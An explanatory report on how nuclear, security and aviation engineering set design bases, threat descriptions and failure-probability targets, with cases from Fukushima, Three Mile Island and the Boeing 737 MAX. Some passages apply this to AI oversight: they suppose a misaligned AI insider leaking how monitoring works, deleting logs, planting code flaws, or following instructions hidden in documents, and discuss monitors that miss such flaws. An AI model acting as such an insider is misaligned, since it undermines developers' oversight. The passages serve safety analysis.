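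For a loss of grid power, for example, the traditional analysis assumes that one diesel generator also fails. A design extension condition can assume that all the diesel generators fail, so the designer might add a different kind of generator in another building. The agency's *Draft Safety Guide DS508* (2022) also lists features that let workers connect portable power supplies.

Analysts test for cliff-edge effects, in which a slightly more severe event causes much more harm. At Fukushima, water that stayed below the main buildings could wreck pumps on the shore, but water a little higher could pour into the basements and disable most of the power supply. Showing that a plant survives the design-basis wave doesn't show how much higher the water can rise before such a jump in harm. To find out, analysts can raise the assumed water level in steps until the plant loses an essential function.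 If the margin is too small, the owner can seal the room containing the vulnerable equipment or move the equipment uphill.

The IAEA's *SSG-68 Design of Nuclear Installations Against External Events Excluding Earthquakes* recommends choosing events beyond the design basis for this purpose. The IAEA's requirements are stricter for the equipment that provides the last protection against a large or early release. This equipment must have some margin even against hazards more severe than those in the design basis.

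The IAEA requires "practical elimination" of the worst accidents, such as a core melt that releases radioactivity before people nearby can take shelter or leave. Designers must show either that such an accident is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The second option relies on the same kind of judgement about credibility that went wrong in Japan.

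Joint Project (2023), a paper from anti-nuclear campaigners, argues that a probability below some cut-off is not enough to claim practical elimination. Fukushima supports this argument, because TEPCO's calculated probabilities had left out flooding.

The United States took a different approach. In *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the NRC turned its post-Fukushima orders into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155. The rule requires a plan for natural disasters that assumes safeguards have been lost, whatever the cause. According to the eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, the owner must assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and normal access to the water that carries its heat away. The owner must still be able to cool the cores and the used-fuel pools and protect the containment. The plan has to work for every reactor on the site at once, with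 outside help for as long as necessary.

A separate part of the rule covers explosions and fires that destroy large areas of a plant. Owners must also train their staff and install gauges that can be read remotely to check the water level in the used-fuel pools. At Fukushima, nobody could tell how much water the pools held, and helicopters dropped water on one building even though the fuel in its pool was still covered.

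The rule requires emergency equipment to be protected only against natural events no larger than those in the design basis. A larger flood could therefore destroy both the installed pumps and the portable ones meant to replace them. Outside help reduces this risk if the roads are passable.

The commissioners removed the staff draft's requirements on re-evaluated hazards and drills, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, although the accompanying guidance still covers drills. They approved the final rule by three votes to two, Power Magazine reported in *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

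Both accidents show that a design basis needs a plan for accidents that exceed it. The plan should assume that the listed safeguards have been lost, without requiring anyone to explain how. It should rely on equipment and instruments likely to survive whatever disabled the safeguards, and on people who have practised using them. It should also set a deadline for putting temporary protection in place when new evidence challenges the design basis. Babcock & Wilcox had its engineer's warning for more than a year, and TEPCO had a calculation of roughly the right wave height, but neither company acted in time.

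### How far the original designs still helped

Plants built to a design basis have also survived conditions outside it. At five of the six Fukushima reactors, the shaking was significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it caused notable damage to safety equipment. Four other nuclear plants on the same coast shut down safely, though the earthquake and tsunami affected them to different degrees.

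At Three Mile Island, the containment held despite the melted core and the hydrogen burn. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The highest possible dose at the site boundary was less than 0.1 rem above background, compared with the 25 rem used in the AEC's siting rules. The much-criticised focus on the worst accident had helped here. Designers had made the building strong enough to withstand the steam from a large pipe break, and the siting rules had assumed that it would have to hold radioactivity from a melted core.

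Cooling equipment at Fukushima also outlasted its specification, which gave some of the crews much more time:

| Reactor | Cooling after the flood | Estimated start of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Operators had just paused the cooling system and could not restart it | 4–5 hours after the tsunami |
| Unit 2 | A steam-driven pump ran for about 68 hours without battery power | About 76 hours |
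| Unit 3 | Two steam-driven pumps ran in turn, under battery control | About 43 hours |

The pump at Unit 2 was designed to run for at least four hours and ran 17 times that long. The core still melted, because the operators could not lower the pressure and inject water from another source soon enough.

These cases show that a design basis can protect a plant against accidents that exceed it, but unevenly. Japanese engineers had designed conservatively for shaking, so the plant had reserves when the shaking exceeded their estimate, but they had left no comparable reserve for flooding. A margin against one hazard is therefore little evidence of a margin against another, and a plant's owner can rely on a margin only after testing for it.

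Units 5 and 6 survived because they had been shut down for some time and were producing less heat, and because one generator was still running. It was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps, and it stood in a separate building on higher ground, away from the flooded basement. Workers connected it to Unit 5 as well, and it supplied enough power to cool both reactors.

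## How is a human adversary written into a design basis threat?

Unlike the flood at Fukushima, a saboteur who knows a plant can deliberately target its last working generator. Security planners therefore need a different kind of design basis from the one reactor designers use for pipe breaks and floods.

Attackers study a site's defences and go where they are weakest, whereas the chance that a pipe breaks does not depend on where the plant has put its emergency equipment. Suppose a site has three entrances, and its guards would stop 99% of attacks at two of them and 80% at the third. If attackers picked an entrance at random, about 7% of attacks would succeed. Attackers who know the site will all use the third entrance, and 20% of their attacks will succeed even if the site puts better locks on the other two.

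Probabilities calculated for independent failures also don't apply to deliberate attacks. Two pumps may hardly ever fail together by chance, but a saboteur with two explosive charges can destroy both. Security staff therefore look for target sets. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the core or expose the used fuel. The single-failure criterion tests whether a plant can safely lose any one component, whereas an attacker tries to destroy a whole target set. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, said in *Nuclear Engineering International* in 2010 that some plants had target sets with only one member because their designers did not consider sabotage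 and put supposedly independent systems too close together.

Planners cannot easily sort attacks by frequency either. Few people have attacked well-guarded facilities, and the number who try depends partly on how well guarded the facilities look. A design basis threat therefore describes the attackers without specifying the attack. The NRC calls its own versions general descriptions of the attributes of adversaries whom a plant must defend against "with high assurance". The plant's owner then works out what such people could do at that site.

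### Assessing the threat

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) gives governments a non-binding, step-by-step method that starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, customs officers, the armed forces, the nuclear regulator and plant operators pool what they know about who might attack. Analysts then judge how trustworthy and technically expert each source is, and discard information that is not credible.

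The assessment separates an adversary's motivation, intention and capability. Motivation is the reason for attacking, such as money, ideology, a grudge or coercion. Intention is what the adversary wants to do, such as steal material or sabotage a reactor. Capability covers numbers, weapons, skills, knowledge and access. The IAEA lists 20 attributes for analysts to consider, from sources of funding to willingness to risk death, and accepts that analysts will not have data on all of them.

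Analysts use past attacks as evidence, but the IAEA warns that a security system designed only for known threats may fail against future ones. Analysts should therefore include credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated. They can also look at attacks on other kinds of critical infrastructure.

### From assessment to design basis threat

The government turns this assessment into a design basis threat in five tasks: screening, collating, adjusting for policy, tailoring and finalising.

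Screening begins with the targets where an attack could release more radioactivity than the government considers acceptable. Planners drop adversaries who lack the ability to cause such a release, then those who have neither the motive nor the intention. The IAEA urges caution about dropping highly capable adversaries merely because they seem to lack a motive, since the evidence about motives may be poor.

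When planners judge an adversary's ability, they must ignore the defences already in place. Suppose they leave burglars with hand tools out of a vault's design basis threat because such burglars cannot open its current door. If the owner later wants a cheaper door, nothing in the document requires the strong one, and those burglars can get in once it is gone. The IAEA gives this kind of removal as its reason for the rule, which it describes as deliberately conservative. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving sabotage off its list of threats because the current monitoring would catch it, since the list would then contain no reason to keep the monitoring.

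Planners must also record why they excluded each adversary, and reconsider if new information affects those reasons. If they excluded a group because it had no explosives expert, they would need to reconsider after a report that it had recruited one. For information too urgent to wait for a full reassessment, the IAEA suggests alert levels agreed in advance, each with a set of extra measures that operators put in place when the government raises the level.

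Collating means grouping the remaining adversaries into types and describing each type's attributes. At this step, the IAEA forbids planners from simply combining the most extreme attributes of different adversaries, because the combination must be one that could realistically occur. For example, an assessment might include a militia of 40, a hacker who writes original malware, and a technician who has worked at the plant for 20 years. Combining the worst of each produces 40 fighters who all write original malware and know the plant as well as the technician does. There may be no such group, and defending against it could cost far more than defending against all three real adversaries.

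Reactor analysts, by contrast, combine pessimistic assumptions under Appendix K, which adds extra margin. They can do this because physics limits how bad each input can get. A planner who keeps adding extremes to a human adversary ends up back at the worst-case standard, because human attributes have no such limits.

The realism rule can fail because planners may misjudge which attributes go together. According to Lyman, the conventional wisdom behind the early US design basis threat was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. A large group therefore seemed unlikely to stay secret. But the September 11 plot involved 19 hijackers, and the plotters prepared for months inside the United States without being caught.

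Planners can add margin openly when they adjust the threat for policy. They may raise the assumed capabilities to allow for uncertain data, for threats that will grow, or for attackers on whom they have little or no intelligence. They may also weigh the cost of protection against its benefits, which can lead them to lower the assumed capabilities. Because this adjustment comes after collating, good records will show how much of the final threat comes from evidence and how much from policy.

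The government must also decide how capable an attacker has to be before stopping the attack becomes mainly the government's job. The design basis threat includes only attackers below that threshold. Operators may still have to help against stronger attackers, and the government's contingency plan covers the rest of the response.

Tailoring fits the description to a site or activity. The description for a plant on a river may have to include boats, and a shipment of used fuel faces threats that depend on its route. Finalising means collecting comments from other authorities and the people affected. One designated authority then decides the content and takes responsibility for it. The IAEA suggests reviewing the result every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if events change the threat.

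An appendix to the guide contains a model design basis threat, which is a form with the answers left blank. Planners fill it in twice, once for armed attackers and once for unarmed ones. This is a shortened version:

| Part of the form | Attribute | What planners enter |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Theft, sabotage | Yes or no for each |
| Common attributes | Number of attackers | A number |
| | Funding | Low or high |
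| | Insider support | Active or passive, violent or non-violent |
| | Tactics | Stealth, force or both |
| | Planning skills | Such as staging a diversion or combining a physical attack with a cyber attack |
| Physical attributes | Willingness to kill, willingness to die | Yes or no for each |
| | Route | Air, road, rail, water or underground |
| | Weapons and explosives | Types, and the quantity of explosives (armed attackers only) |
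| | Tools | Power tools, hand tools or tools found on site |
| Cyber attributes | Software | Standard tools, malware or tools the attackers wrote |
| | Ability to influence the supply chain | Yes or no |
| | Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacks |
| | Contributing insider | Ordinary user, administrator or outside supplier |

Most of these entries describe what attackers can do and what they are willing to do. The form has no space for their ideology or the organisation they belong to, because two groups with the same entries require the same defences.

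A government can start writing a design basis threat without knowing an adversary's intentions. The IAEA recommends considering one even for lower-consequence facilities if the threat assessment finds a highly capable adversary whose intentions are unknown, or if the data are too uncertain. AI developers are in a similar position with capable models whose aims they cannot determine.

### The American design basis threat

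The United States publishes part of its design basis threat as section 73.1 of the nuclear regulations. There are two versions, one for sabotage that could release radioactivity and one for the theft of material usable in a bomb. Power reactors have to defend against the first. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, as it stood in July 2026, the sabotage version includes:

- a violent assault, a stealthy attack or a deception, by a force that can act as one group at one entrance, as several groups or individuals at several entrances, or as a mixture of the two
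- well-trained and dedicated attackers, some of whose skills may be military, who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to attack
- knowledgeable help from inside the plant
- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for use on land and water
- a vehicle bomb on land or water, which the attackers may coordinate with an assault
- an internal threat
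- a cyber attack.

A plant has to be ready for each way the attackers could divide their force. Guards who could defeat one large group at the main gate, but not three small ones at different fences, would not meet the requirement. The regulation gives no further detail on the last two items. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that introduced the current wording, explains that a cyber attack could alter or destroy data, block access to computers, or stop computers and the equipment they control from working.

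The NRC keeps the number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons in separate documents that only cleared people with a need to know may read. It can revise those documents without changing the regulation, as long as the new details stay within the regulation's wording. This makes the threat description quicker to update and harder for attackers to learn, but the public cannot check how demanding it is.

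The NRC has, however, explained how it chose the number. Its analysts compared group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. They also studied terrorist training manuals and the much smaller number of attacks on protected facilities. Measuring group size required judgement, because the same attack could be counted in different ways. One US government report treated September 11 as four separate but coordinated hijackings by groups of about five, while the FBI treated it as a single act by a group of 19 in four teams.

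The NRC's staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. A tactic doesn't need to have been used in a past attack, but it isn't enough that somebody can imagine it. The NRC rejected planning for every conceivable attack because there is no limit to what people can conceive.

The NRC also limits the design basis threat to the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. This excludes aircraft attacks, since stopping them takes military weapons. The limit is compatible with the IAEA's rule against counting existing defences, because that rule is about whether an adversary can cause harm, while the limit is about who is responsible for stopping it. But this holds only if someone else defends against attackers above the limit. Lyman argued in 2010 that the government had taken only "baby steps" towards doing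 so.

### From three attackers to the 2007 rule

The NRC's regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. According to Lyman, the one in force in the 1990s was a single team of three attackers, helped by one insider who supplied information but did not join the assault. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and strengthened the threat again by order in April 2003. In 2005 Congress told it to revise the regulation as well and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and large coordinated teams (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, 2014).

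Many of the changes in the 2007 rule removed limits from the old wording. The old sabotage version described an attack by "several persons" who might have a four-wheel-drive vehicle and weapons "up to and including" automatic ones. The new version covers other land vehicles and boats, and it replaces "up to and including" with "including", which makes automatic weapons an example instead of the maximum. The NRC also stopped describing the insider as one individual, and it added attacks by several groups, bombs carried by boat, bombs coordinated with an assault, and cyber attacks.

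It is harder to say how much the threat grew, because the public wording never reliably showed what plants had to defeat. The old regulation already allowed for active help from an insider, but Lyman reports that the threat used in the 1990s included only a passive one. It is also unclear whether the new words "willing to kill or be killed" changed the threat. The NRC says it had assumed that level of commitment from the beginning, while Lyman writes that terrorists were not believed to be willing to die for their cause. The current number of attackers remains secret, but Lyman cites a 2005 report in *Time* that it was less than double the old one.

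### Testing the defences

A written description of an attacker also makes a realistic test possible. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attacking team with the attributes of the design basis threat tries to reach and "destroy" a complete target set, without live ammunition, while the plant's guards carry out their defensive plan. The NRC designs the scenarios to probe weak points in the plan and judges the result. If the guards fail, the owner must promptly add protection.

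Before September 2001, each plant held the exercises about every eight years, and the NRC had little power to act on failures. The exercises are now compulsory, and each plant is inspected at least every three years, usually with more than one exercise per inspection. The published results below come from Lyman for the years up to 2008, the Congressional Research Service for 2012, the trade magazine POWER for 2014 and the NRC for 2025.

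| Period | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Exercises at plant sites | Guards at nearly half the sites lost a target set to a team of three |
| 2008 | 24 inspections | 2 failures |
| 2012 | 23 inspections | 1 exercise with a complete target set destroyed or damaged |
| 2014 | 23 exercises | 1 failure |
| 2025 | 33 exercises in 18 inspections | 30 effective, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective |

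Performance has clearly improved since the 1990s, even though the mock attacker is now stronger. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some count sites, some inspections and some exercises. The numbers are also small. Two failures in 33 exercises is a rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 20%, even if the exercises were independent samples. The 2025 figures predate changes to the inspection programme that the NRC planned to introduce in July 2026.

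Exercises have other limits as forecasts of a real attack. In the earlier programme, plant managers knew the date months ahead. In 2007 Wackenhut managed the mock attackers and also supplied the guards at many plants. The NRC acknowledged that this could look like a conflict of interest, separated the two functions, and barred attackers from taking part at their home sites. Lyman's main complaint was that a plant that barely passed could look as safe as one that won easily. The "marginal" rating in the 2025 results partly addresses this complaint.

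The old exercises could not have shown that a team of three attackers was too small an assumption, however many times the NRC ran them, because the mock attackers always matched the design basis threat.

### Insiders

Fences, gates and guards are mainly meant to stop people who have no right to enter. The IAEA defines an insider as someone with authorised access to a facility, an activity or sensitive information who could use it to commit or assist a malicious act. Some insiders take the job in order to attack, and others turn against their employer later. Outsiders may also coerce or deceive an employee into helping them.

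Planners classify insiders by what they do. A passive insider provides information, such as a floor plan or the times when guards change shift. An active insider takes part, such as by opening a door, disabling an alarm or joining the assault, and the IAEA divides active insiders into violent and non-violent. Because a passive insider may never trip an equipment alarm, the main protection is to limit what each employee knows. Against an active insider, a plant can require two people for sensitive tasks or ensure that nobody can switch off an alarm unnoticed.

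The American regulation includes insiders in two places, as helpers of an outside force and as a threat in their own right. Access makes someone an insider. A commenter asked the NRC to treat as insiders any police officers and National Guard troops who might be working for the attackers. The NRC refused because officers and troops do not have unescorted access to the protected part of the plant. A corrupt officer who came to help in an emergency would count as an outside attacker using deception.

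By that test, an AI system is an insider if a company has given it a password and a set of tools, but not if it only answers questions from the public. A developer might use an insider system to write code, run experiments or check the work of other models. If it were misaligned, it could act as a passive insider by telling another model or an outside attacker how the monitoring works, or as an active one by deleting a log or planting a flaw in the code. It could also help an outsider unwittingly, like a deceived employee, if the outsider hid instructions in a document it was asked to read.

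The IAEA's cyber categories fit such a system fairly closely. An ordinary user, an administrator and an outside supplier can each do different damage, and an AI system can hold any of these roles, depending on the permissions its developer grants. Screening is harder to apply to AI. The NRC requires plant owners to investigate people and check their criminal records before giving them unescorted access, but a newly trained model has no comparable record to check.

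## How does aviation decide how improbable a failure must be?

Aircraft designers, unlike security planners, assign probabilities to what can go wrong, partly because their analysis excludes deliberate attacks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers outside events such as lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage. Most of the remaining risks come from equipment that breaks at rates engineers can estimate.

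The circular describes one acceptable way, though not the only one, to comply with section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the systems of large aircraft. The FAA rewrote that section in its final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

### Failure conditions and their targets

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they take each of the aircraft's functions, such as showing the pilots their airspeed, and ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. The resulting effects on the aircraft and the people in or near it are called failure conditions. A blank airspeed display and a wrong one are separate failure conditions, and the wrong one may be worse because pilots may trust it.

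Engineers then class each condition by severity, and the class determines how rare it must be:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Required rarity | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Distress and possibly injuries, significantly more work for the crew | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
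| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A fifth class, for failures that don't affect safety, has no probability target. The old rule, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, had only two levels. Conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing had to be extremely improbable, and less serious ones had to be improbable.

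The verbal terms have definitions too. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur on any aircraft of a given type during the fleet's whole life. The numerical limits roughly fit this definition. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A condition at the catastrophic limit would then occur 0.06 times on average, one at the hazardous limit six times, and one at the major limit 600 times.

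The FAA treats these limits as approximate because data on component failures are imprecise. It may accept a calculated probability up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic limit. But a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can happen.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

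Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. All three inputs were imprecise, and the count of 100 was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the intended total even though each condition met its limit. Even with 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet in the example above would have six catastrophic accidents.

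In practice many conditions should fall well below the limit. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because the method as a whole has produced acceptable safety in service. That record is better evidence for the limit than the original derivation, but it comes from aircraft whose designers also followed the rest of the method.

Another important requirement resembles the nuclear single-failure criterion. Designers must show that losing any one part during a flight would not be catastrophic, however reliable the part is. The FAA allows an exception where any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure simply would not occur, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

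### Splitting the budget between two channels

Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control computers, or channels, and can fly safely with either one. Losing both during a one-hour flight would be catastrophic, so the budget for that event is 10⁻⁹. If each channel fails independently with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of losing both is:

(3 × 10⁻⁵) × (3 × 10⁻⁵) = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

The design meets its target with channels that each fail about once in 33,000 hours, a rate a manufacturer can check against test and service records. To meet the same target, a single computer would have to run for an average of 114,000 years before failing.

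If 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the common-cause contribution is 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the whole budget. At 0.1%, it would still be 30 times the budget. The shared portion would have to fall to about one failure in 300,000 to fit into what remains of the budget, and engineers would have to observe hundreds of thousands of channel failures to confirm that.

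The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent, so the ban applies to the set whatever its calculated probability. To find links between failures, engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, study particular events such as a fire or a burst tyre, and look for mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect several channels. They might then move one computer to another compartment and give it its own power supply.

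If a backup fails without anyone noticing, the aircraft flies normally but is one failure away from disaster. If the backup fails once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed can reach 1 in 1,000 just before a check. The active channel must then fail no more than once in a million hours to keep the chance of losing both at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

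The 2024 rule limits such cases. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than a flight, the manufacturer must show that adding fault tolerance is impractical. The total probability of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure must be at most 1 in 1,000, and once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no worse than remote. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure with a probability of 4 in 1,000 combines with an active failure that occurs once in 10 million hours. Their combined probability, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is within the limit for catastrophic failures, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure's probability exceeds 1 in 1,000.

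### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

A software fault is present in every copy of the program from the day of delivery, rather than developing through wear, and the program misbehaves whenever the inputs trigger it. Two channels running the same program can therefore fail at the same moment, so the multiplication in the example is meaningless for software faults.

The FAA separates failures, in which a component stops working as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. Complex software has too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead. This is planned, systematic work to establish with adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors. The work must be more rigorous when the possible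 consequences are worse.

For software, the FAA recognises DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. It has five levels:

| Level | Worst condition the software could contribute to | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
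| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No set coverage |

The objectives include tracing requirements to the code and reviewing test results. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking.

As an example of the last column, suppose a program should lower the nose if the wing's angle is too high and the flaps are up, but a mistake makes it treat the flaps as always up. At Level B, the developers could test one case where both conditions are true and one where neither is, and the faulty program would pass. Level A also requires a case where the angle is too high and the flaps are down. The program would wrongly lower the nose in that test, exposing the mistake.

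Engineers calculate a failure probability for the hardware but rely on the assigned level for the software, and that level is not a probability. Level A software runs in systems with a 10⁻⁹ target, but nobody has demonstrated that meeting the 71 objectives produces software that fails only once in a billion hours. The level also depends on the hazard assessment, so if that assessment gives the wrong class, the developers may do too little checking.

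### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019). In both, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) wrongly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to act only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high.

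AirInsight quotes what Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded about the MCAS hazard assessment after investigating the Lion Air crash. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds and to command up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. The assessment classed unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as major, which did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Because of this lower classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated false activations in a flight simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

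Classifying the failure as major also allowed MCAS to depend on one angle-of-attack sensor, because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). It read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded to the false reading as designed, so checking the code against its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

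The limit for a major condition is 10,000 times looser than the limit for a catastrophic one. Over a million flight hours, a major condition at its limit would occur ten times. Whether each occurrence ends as a frightening incident or a crash depends on whether the crew copes, so the classification was sound only if the assumption about the pilots was correct.

Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. MCAS also activated again after the pilots countered it. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew, together with these repeated activations, were "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA [functional hazard assessment] classification of Major". They also found that the airline and the pilots had contributed to the crash.

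The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the same weakness in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In the NTSB's announcement, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS and set off other warnings, so the crew, if treated as a backup channel, was not independent of the fault it was supposed to correct.

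The FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analyst may assume that the crew acts correctly. The analysis then treats this judgement about people as certain. The 2024 circular recommends more support for the judgement. Manufacturers should verify that the warning appears, that crews will recognise it and that they can act in time. They should also consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing. Complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. An AI developer who relies on staff to notice and stop a misbehaving system makes a similar assumption, and could test it by giving staff several simultaneous alerts, only one of which matters.

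After the Indonesian report, Boeing said it would change MCAS to compare readings from both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, according to World of Aviation. A catastrophic classification would have required this kind of protection from the start, because Boeing would have had to show that no single faulty sensor could cause a crash.

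## Can a learned component be shown to meet an aviation probability target?

A learned component that controls a function whose failure would be catastrophic would have to meet the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. The most direct way to show this is to run the component and count its failures, and the best possible result is a long test with none.

The arithmetic is the same as for reactor accidents. T hours without a failure support 95% confidence only in a rate below about 3/T, so a tester needs about 3 billion failure-free hours to claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. That would take 342,000 years for a single unit, or a century for 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier aviation example would fly only 60 million hours in its lifetime, enough to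 support a claim of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the target rate.

### Ways around the arithmetic

Two papers from 1993 looked for easier ways to show that software meets a very low failure-probability target, and found none that was sufficient. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, first treated the program as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs, and then modelled systems that combine several versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined what other kinds of evidence could add.

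One shortcut is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take if each test lasted a tenth of a second and the target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years, but a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years. Rarely used functions are therefore easier to test, provided that each test takes only a tenth of a second. In practice, systems that receive inputs less often tend to do more work on each one, and checking the answer can take longer than producing it.

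Computers have become much cheaper since then. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They wrote that the main doubts had moved to the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if an output is correct.

An AI developer can run many copies of a model without building any aircraft. A million copies running at once would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, though the oracle would still have to judge all that work. If the oracle misses half of the failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate only doubles. But if it always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtle flaw planted in code, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

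Another shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

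Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

Redundancy also reduces the chance of failure less than multiplying the components' failure probabilities would suggest. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the developers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others.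 When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail too. Failures could be correlated in the same way when one language model checks another.

A long test may not reveal that two versions tend to fail together. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed the failures were independent would calculate a joint rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is a thousand times too low.

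### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually have some prior belief about a failure rate, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine it with test results. To isolate what the test contributes, Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no prior view. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, that probability is 50% for another 1,000 hours, but only about one in a million for another billion.

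Any stronger conclusion has to come from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who wants to claim that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who can run only a thousand hours of tests. That tester must essentially believe the claim before testing begins.

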